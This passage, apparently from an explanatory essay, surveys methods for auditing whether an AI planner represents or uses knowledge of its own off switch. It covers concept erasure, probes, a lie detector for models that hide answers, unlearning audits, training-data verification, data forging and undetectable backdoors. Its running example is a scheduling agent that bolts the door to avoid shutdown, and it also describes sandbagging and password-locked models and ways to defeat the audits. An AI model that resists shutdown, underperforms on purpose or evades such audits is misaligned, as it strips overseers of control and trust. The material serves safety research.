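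The version of LEACE by He and colleagues erases the concept among cases with the same outcome, but leaves the overall link between concept and outcome in place. That suits their X-rays, where predicting the diagnosis is the permitted task. It would be wrong for a planner, because the link between completed jobs and power is the planner's reason to bolt the door.

### Why "present" needs a limit

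Some researchers use causal abstraction to look for a whole algorithm inside a network. They choose a map that translates activations into the algorithm's variables. To test the map, they run the network on two inputs, copy the activations that supposedly store one variable from the first run into the second, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that the test is uninformative if any map is allowed. Under five assumptions, for any network that solves a task and any algorithm for that task, there is a map that matches the two. The most important assumption is that no layer loses information about the input.

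Their experiments went beyond the theorem by showing that the method also worked on networks that could not do the task. In one task, Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it away, and the network has to name Juana as the recipient. The algorithm tracks the order in which the two names appear. With a powerful nonlinear map, untrained language models with random weights matched the algorithm 100% of the time. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only on the fully trained model.

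Sutter and colleagues describe the map in their proof as an extreme form of overfitting, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone can learn such a map from limited data. The learned maps still worked on sentences held back for testing. Simpler maps became sufficient as training went on, so the complexity of the map required is more informative about the network than the success rate alone.

If an auditor allowed every map from activations to concepts, even an untrained network could count as modelling an off switch, and no audit could find the concept absent. The auditor therefore has to limit the maps, and *LEACE* suggests how. If no predictor in a family *V* can beat a constant guess, the network can't use the concept either, provided that *V* is expressive enough compared with the network. For a planner, *V* should include anything that the layers after the probed one can compute.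 A linear probe on a middle layer is too weak, because later layers can combine two activations nonlinearly. An agent that writes out its reasoning and reads it back can compute even more, so its *V* should be larger.

### A concealed-information test

Police examiners sometimes show a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible decoys and look for a stronger bodily response to the true one. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) applies this idea to a model's activations. The test shows the model a multiple-choice question and records the activations at the last token of each option. It calculates the average difference in activations between the right option and the wrong ones, using questions the model is known to answer correctly. On a new question, the test treats the option furthest in the direction of that difference as the one the model "recognises".

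Dingeto told eight models from five families to give wrong answers to questions they could answer. The test identified the right option 70% to 87% of the time. For questions the models could not answer, it did so 28% to 40% of the time, and guessing would be right 25% of the time. The table shows results for versions of one model, Gemma 2 9B, that hid or lost answers in other ways.

| What happened to the model | Right option recognised | Questions it never knew |
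|---|---|---|
| Training to underperform | 85% | 30% |
| A password that unlocks its abilities | 93% | About 30% |
| Circuit breaking | 90% | About 30% |
| Unlearning with RMU | 39% (85% before) | 35% |

The first three models still have the knowledge, and the test detects it. After unlearning, the test gives nearly the same result as it does for questions the model never knew. The result also depends on which layer the auditor probes. In Gemma, recognition peaked at layer 24 of 43 and was near the baseline in the earliest and latest layers, so probing only those layers would have suggested that the model lacked the knowledge.

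Dingeto states several limits. The test can't distinguish erased knowledge from knowledge the model never had. Training a model specifically to defeat the test reduced recognition to the baseline, while the model kept its abilities. The clearest evidence on unlearning comes from a single run. On another model, a different unlearning method reduced recognition only from 91% to 51%.

A designer who has filtered out the location of the emergency stop could use this test by asking which of four panels it is on. But the auditor has to include the right answer among the options, and would not think to include a stand-in that nobody has noticed.

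### Measuring what unlearning leaves behind

*Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (Goel, Ritter and Gurevych, 2026) uses partial information decomposition to compare a model's activations before and after unlearning. This method divides the information two sources give about something into four parts: what is available only from the first, only from the second, from either one, and only from the two combined. In the staircase example, neither switch's position alone gives any information about the power, so the whole bit is available only from the two combined.

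In this audit, the two sources are the original model's activations and the unlearned model's. Both are used to predict whether a text belongs to the set the developer wanted removed. Goel and colleagues call the information about this that both sources contain "residual knowledge". They estimate it by training a linear probe on each model's final layer and requiring the two probes to agree.

They tested models fine-tuned on profiles of 200 invented authors, some of which the models then had to unlearn. "Forget quality" is an existing measure of how closely the unlearned model's output resembles that of a model retrained without those profiles. These are the results for Gemma:

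| Method | Forget quality (higher is better) | Residual knowledge, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Gradient difference | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| NPO | 0.73 | 0.23 |
| SimNPO | 0.73 | 0.13 |
| RMU | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| Retraining without the profiles | 1.00 | 0.003 |

NPO and SimNPO score the same on output, but one leaves almost twice as much residual knowledge as the other. RMU leaves the least, although its output looks worse. The near-zero result for the retrained model shows that the probes weren't just detecting a difference in the texts. Residual knowledge also correlated with how often fine-tuning attacks undid the unlearning (0.60 to 0.71 across three model families). A standard test for training data correlated less strongly (0.39 to 0.51).

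Goel and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate is a lower bound, so although a high score is enough to fail a model, a low one doesn't show that the knowledge is absent. The probes are linear, so if both models stored the states of the two switches but never their product, the audit would find no residual knowledge about the power.

RMU performed best in this audit and looked like true erasure in Dingeto's, but relearning tests have recovered much of what it supposedly removed. Both audits examined activations, which RMU disrupts. Relearning tests also detect what remains in the model's parameters, so an auditor needs both kinds of test.

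### Concepts that a model is ready to put into words

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) starts from the model's output instead of a concept chosen in advance. Its tool, the Jacobian lens, identifies what a model is "poised to verbalize". According to MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), the lens measures how each activation affects later output, averaged over many contexts. The researchers call the resulting set of representations the J-space. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model.

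In an example from Anthropic's research, once "France" is active in the J-space, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. An auditor could look for "power" or "switch" while the scheduling agent decides whether to bolt the door. Finding either would be good evidence that the agent has the concept and can reason with it.

Failing to find either would prove much less. Anthropic reports that the J-space plays no part in most of what Claude does, including speaking fluently and recalling simple facts. When researchers blocked it, Claude still held normal conversations but lost its more demanding abilities. A habit of bolting the door could therefore operate outside the J-space. A stand-in may also have no word for the lens to find.

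### Dictionaries of features

A sparse autoencoder produces an inventory of what a network represents. It is a second network, trained to rebuild each set of the first network's activations by adding together a few directions, or "features", from a large dictionary. Researchers label each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it. An auditor might hope to read the labels and confirm that none concerns shutdown.

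The method assumes that concepts correspond to directions. Sutter and colleagues trace this assumption to the linear representation hypothesis, and cite growing evidence that networks also encode some concepts nonlinearly. The staircase switches show how an audit could miss such a concept. A dictionary with the four entries "first switch up", "first switch down", "second switch up" and "second switch down" rebuilds the activations perfectly. Each entry is active equally often with the power on and with it off, so none would be labelled "power".

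A different dictionary, with one entry for each combination of positions, rebuilds the activations just as well and contains two entries that are active only when the power is on. The size of the dictionary partly determines which kind a researcher gets. For ten facts with two values each, a dictionary with one entry per value needs 20 entries, while a dictionary with one entry per combination needs 1,024. A feature may therefore be missing because of the researcher's choices and not because of anything in the network.

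Real autoencoders also reconstruct activations imperfectly, and the part they fail to reconstruct may contain the concept. The concept of shutdown is especially easy to miss if it is rare in the text used to train the autoencoder, because leaving it out adds little to the total error.

### Present or used

A probe can find a concept that the network never uses. To test whether the network uses a concept, researchers change the activations and watch what the network does.

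*LEACE* reports an experiment of this kind on parts of speech. Erasing linear information about them from every layer of Meta's language model LLaMA 7B raised its prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Erasing the same number of random directions left the error at 0.69, so the increase came from losing parts of speech rather than from the editing itself. A cruder erasure method raised the error to 3.24, so a researcher using only that method would have overestimated how much the model relies on parts of speech.

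A network can also use a concept in a different layer from the one where a probe reads it best. In BERT, an older language model, linear probes read parts of speech best in the earlier layers, but erasing them did the most damage in layer 11. An auditor who found a representation of the off switch in one layer would still have to find out where, if anywhere, it affects the agent's choices.

Researchers can also add a concept. Dingeto added the "recognised" direction to the activations of a wrong option, and Gemma then chose that option 18.9% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random directions. The direction can therefore influence the answer, but removing it to test whether the model relies on it gave inconclusive results.

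For the scheduling agent, an auditor could use LEACE to erase linear information about the switch, then have the agent choose again between goals for 20 jobs. Before the edit, the agent accepted "at most 1 fails" with the door bolted but insisted on "at most 3 fail" with it open. If this difference remains after erasing random directions but disappears after erasing the switch information, the agent was using what the auditor erased. If the difference remains after both edits, the agent may still be relying on the switch through a nonlinear encoding, such as the product of two activations, which LEACE does not remove.

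## Auditing the training record, and what no audit can show

An auditor who finds no sign of the off switch in a network's activations can't rule out an encoding that the probes missed. The auditor can also check how the developer made the model. If no document about the switch went into training, the auditor has some reason to expect that the model lacks detailed knowledge of it. The developer would have to hand over several things for this check, and they support different claims.

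| Item | What the auditor can check with it |
|---|---|
| Training corpus | Whether the data that the developer declares contain a given text |
| Code and settings | What each training step should have done with those data |
| Checkpoints (copies of the parameters saved during training) | Whether rerunning part of the training on the declared data gives the saved result |
| Random seeds | Whether the starting parameters and the order of the data came from a fixed procedure or from the developer's own choice |
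| Final parameters | Whether the record ends in the model that the developer deploys |

Searching the corpus is the easiest check. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) describes a search of the released training data for OLMo 2, an open language model. The researchers picked documents they hoped the model had never seen and compared them with all 8.3 tebibytes of the data. They replaced 156 documents that shared at least 40 consecutive words with it. They note that shorter or heavily paraphrased overlaps may remain.

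A search covers only the corpus that the developer declares, so the auditor also needs evidence that this corpus produced the model. According to *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), hashes (short fingerprints that change if a file changes) can show that nobody has altered the stored record, but only rerunning some of the computation can show that the developer carried out the training honestly.

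### A protocol from 2023

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, proposed a way for a developer to prove which data produced a model. The developer gives a trusted auditor the data, code, settings and checkpoints. The auditor then takes six steps:

1. Check that the last checkpoint is the model in question.
2. Hash the whole dataset, together with a number that the developer picks, to get a random seed. The seed determines the starting parameters, the order of the data and a set of documents to hold out from training.
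3. Check that the first checkpoint has those starting parameters.
4. Run cheap tests on every segment of training between two checkpoints, using about 1% of its documents, and list the segments that look suspicious.
5. Add some randomly chosen segments to the list.
6. Retrain every listed segment and compare the result with the saved checkpoint, allowing for small differences between computers.

The main test that needs little compute relies on memorization, which Choi and colleagues measure as the model's average error on held-out documents minus its error on a training document. They trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 and found that memorization of a document was highest, on average, at the checkpoint right after the model trained on it, a pattern that invented checkpoints lack.

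The protocol catches several known frauds. If a developer joins two training runs together, the parameters jump and the model shows no memory of the earlier data. If the developer hides the jump by inventing checkpoints in between, the invented checkpoints fail the memorization test. Claiming more data than the model trained on is also detectable, because the model hasn't memorized the skipped documents.

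When a developer claims to have left shutdown out of the training data, the main danger is that it declares a filtered corpus but secretly trains on documents about shutdown as well. The memorization test can't detect this, because the auditor doesn't have the hidden documents. Retraining segments of the run can detect it, and in one test, adding 5% computer code to a single segment changed its result enough to notice. But the GPT-2 run had 18 segments, so an auditor who retrained two at random would have only an 11% chance of picking the altered one. A large addition also causes an unusual change in the parameters, which helps the auditor choose which segments to retrain. Choi and colleagues concede that a modest addition to a few segments would escape detection.

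The tests that don't require retraining take an estimated 1.3% of the compute used for the original training. Retraining two of the 18 segments would add another 11%. The protocol also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, which is a serious gap for planners that learn by acting. Nobody knows their training data in advance, so the data can't be hashed before training starts.

### Certificates made during training

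Newer systems collect evidence during training. Some use zero-knowledge proofs, which let a developer prove a statement without revealing the data behind it. The developer first commits to the data, for instance by publishing a hash, and can't swap them later. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), some of these proofs cover every training step, while others take less computation and certify a single property, such as the model's score on inputs that the auditor picks. A score is weak evidence that data were excluded, since models trained on different data can reach the same score. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) ties proofs of fine-tuning to the data's origin and to a policy on the data.

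Proving every step is slow. Another option is to train inside secure hardware that can prove to a remote auditor which program it is running. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) explains that this is often impractical for large models, because they need graphics chips and most secure hardware today is in ordinary processors. *OVIG* (2026) adds that the guarantee fails if the hardware's isolation is broken.

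*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) offers a compromise. At every training step, a program records fingerprints of the batch of data and of the model's state before and after. Each record has to begin where the last one ended, so the developer can't add unrecorded training between them. Once the developer has committed to a step's result, the program decides at random whether to replay the step. In tests on a model with 2 billion parameters, replaying 1% of steps, the program made training at most 19% slower and used at most 11% more memory.

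If each training step has a 1% chance of being replayed, and a replay always exposes a false step, the probability that *k* false steps all go undetected is 0.99<sup>*k*</sup>. This is 99% for one false step, 37% for 100 and 5% for 300. Tice and colleagues changed a model's behaviour with a billion tokens, which would take about 2,000 steps at half a million tokens each. The audit would almost certainly catch a hidden final stage of that size, but it would probably miss a single batch about the emergency stop.

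The certificate lets an auditor check whether a particular text was left out of the training data. It stores a hash of every run of *L* consecutive tokens in that data, and the auditor hashes the runs in the text and looks for matches. This finds only exact copies, so if *L* is 40, changing one token in every 40 is enough to avoid a match.

The fast version also depends on the developer being unable to imitate or alter the program that writes the records. Liu and Sharma call this an engineering assumption, and describe a slower version that relies on cryptographic proof instead. They also require the training procedure to have a short description, so that knowledge can enter only through the recorded data. Without that rule, a developer could list only old books and have a modern model grade the answers, as Levine and colleagues openly did with talkie.

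When the developer supplies no training record, statistical tests can still provide some evidence. *Detecting Non-Membership in LLM Training Data via Rank Correlations* (Shetty, Haque and colleagues, 2026) uses only the probabilities that models give to each token. Two models tend to rank a dataset's tokens more similarly when neither has trained on it than when one has. The test correctly identified models that had not trained on particular datasets, and it did not clear any that had. It could help show that a developer didn't use a certain collection of shutdown manuals, but not that the model had read nothing about shutdown.

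### Different data, same parameters

*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) shows why a model's final parameters can't prove that data were left out of its training. A developer who is asked to delete a document and retrain could instead keep the old model and edit its training record, replacing every batch that contains the document with one that doesn't but has nearly the same effect. The paper calls this forging.

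Forging is possible because a standard training step uses only the average gradient of a batch:

*w*<sub>*t*+1</sub> = *w*<sub>*t*</sub> − *η* × (average gradient of the batch)

Here *w* is the parameters and *η* is the step size. In a model with one parameter, two documents with gradients of 1 and 3 have the same average as two with gradients of 1.5 and 2.5, so either pair leads to the same next value. With millions of parameters, an exact match is unlikely. But an auditor who reruns a step on another computer has to tolerate some error *ε*, so the forged batch only has to match to within *ε*.

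Large batches make forging easier. If the gradients of single documents have variance *σ*<sup>2</sup>, the average over *b* documents has variance *σ*<sup>2</sup>/*b*, so two large batches from the same source are both close to the overall mean and therefore to each other. Thudi and colleagues prove that forging is possible at any tolerance above zero if the developer can choose the batch size and collect unlimited data. The developer can then extend almost any dataset into one that can be forged from a second dataset with no examples in common.

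They also tried it on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. For each step that used an unwanted image, they sampled many batches without it and kept the batch whose result was closest to the original. With batches of 1,000 images, the error was about 10<sup>−6</sup>. They concluded that an auditor has to verify the training process, because neither the parameters nor a log of checkpoints is enough.

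Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, asked how large *ε* needs to be. Computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. An auditor can measure this rounding noise and reject any larger error. Existing forging methods often produce errors several orders of magnitude larger than the noise, which makes them easy to detect. Suliman and colleagues also report Baluta and colleagues' argument for tolerating no error, a standard that is realistic only if the auditor has the original hardware and software.

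A better attack might still succeed. Suliman and colleagues find that infinitely many batches may give exactly the same gradient, but that most are invalid, such as batches containing images with impossible pixel values. They conjecture that finding a valid one may be computationally infeasible. *The Measure of Deception* (Dixit, Hui and Saab, 2025) bounds the size of the set of data points that can forge a step. The bound shrinks in proportion to *ε*<sup>(*d*−*r*)/2</sup>, where *ε* is the tolerance, *d* is the number of dimensions of a data point and *r* is a smaller number that depends on the model. If *d* − *r* is 10, a tolerance 100 times stricter shrinks the bound by a factor of 10 billion. A forger is therefore very unlikely to find such a point by chance and would have to engineer one, which statistical tests might detect as unusual.

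The forger also needs to know the checkpoints before choosing the replacement data. Choi and colleagues' protocol prevents this by deriving the order of the data from a hash of the whole dataset, so replacing one document reshuffles all the others. Hiding a whole subject would be harder still. If 1% of documents mention shutdown and a batch holds 500 documents, more than 99% of batches contain at least one that mentions it, and the forger would have to replace nearly all the batches.

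### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A backdoor makes a model behave differently when its input contains a secret trigger. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows how a malicious developer can add to any model a backdoor that no efficient test of its behaviour can detect. The method uses a digital signature, a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The model behaves normally unless its input carries a valid signature. A tester without the key would have to forge a signature to see any difference, and cryptographers assume that no efficient method can do this.

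That construction defeats an auditor who can only try inputs, but another defeats even an auditor who also has the architecture, the parameters and the training data. This second construction applies to one type of learning, in which training fits weights to randomly generated features. The developer uses the prescribed data and algorithm, and tampers only with the random numbers.

The auditor therefore needs to control the seeds as well as see the data. Choi and colleagues' hashed seed removes most of the developer's freedom, but the developer still picks one 32-bit number and so can choose among about 4.3 billion seeds.

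The result means that no efficient behavioural test can certify an omission in every possible model. A dishonest developer could build a planner that reacts to its off switch only after receiving a signed message. Such a planner would pass 300 or even 300 million trials without showing any sign of the concept.

This worst case requires someone who wants to hide something. A concept that returns because it helps a planner complete jobs must respond to ordinary inputs, such as an open door, so it affects choices that a tester can observe. Training for accuracy does not reward locking the concept behind a signature. An accidental encoding, such as the product of two switches, can still be hard to find, but nobody has designed it to defeat the auditor. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) makes a similar distinction in its title, for backdoors created by tampering with training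 data. It also cites work by Goldwasser and others from 2025 on removing backdoors without detecting them, which would help a designer who cares more about a clean model than about a certificate.

### When the record is perfect

If the training record is complete and genuine, and nobody has planted anything, it proves that certain documents were absent from training. But even an auditor who reads every document in the corpus can't determine from that what the network learned, whereas reading every state of a hand-written model is enough to determine what it can represent.

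A network can even reproduce a text that its training data did not contain. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) describes training sets that excluded every run of a certain number of consecutive tokens from six chosen texts. Models trained on them still completed the texts word for word. A certificate based on hashed runs, like Liu and Sharma's, could correctly list all six as excluded.

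A planner can use a concept even when the words for it have been removed, because it can infer much of what it needs from the remaining data. In the server example, a search for text about shutdown would not flag the job records, although they are enough to teach a planner to bolt the door. An auditor with the full record could find the pattern by comparing completion rates with the door bolted and open, but only if they thought to check the door.
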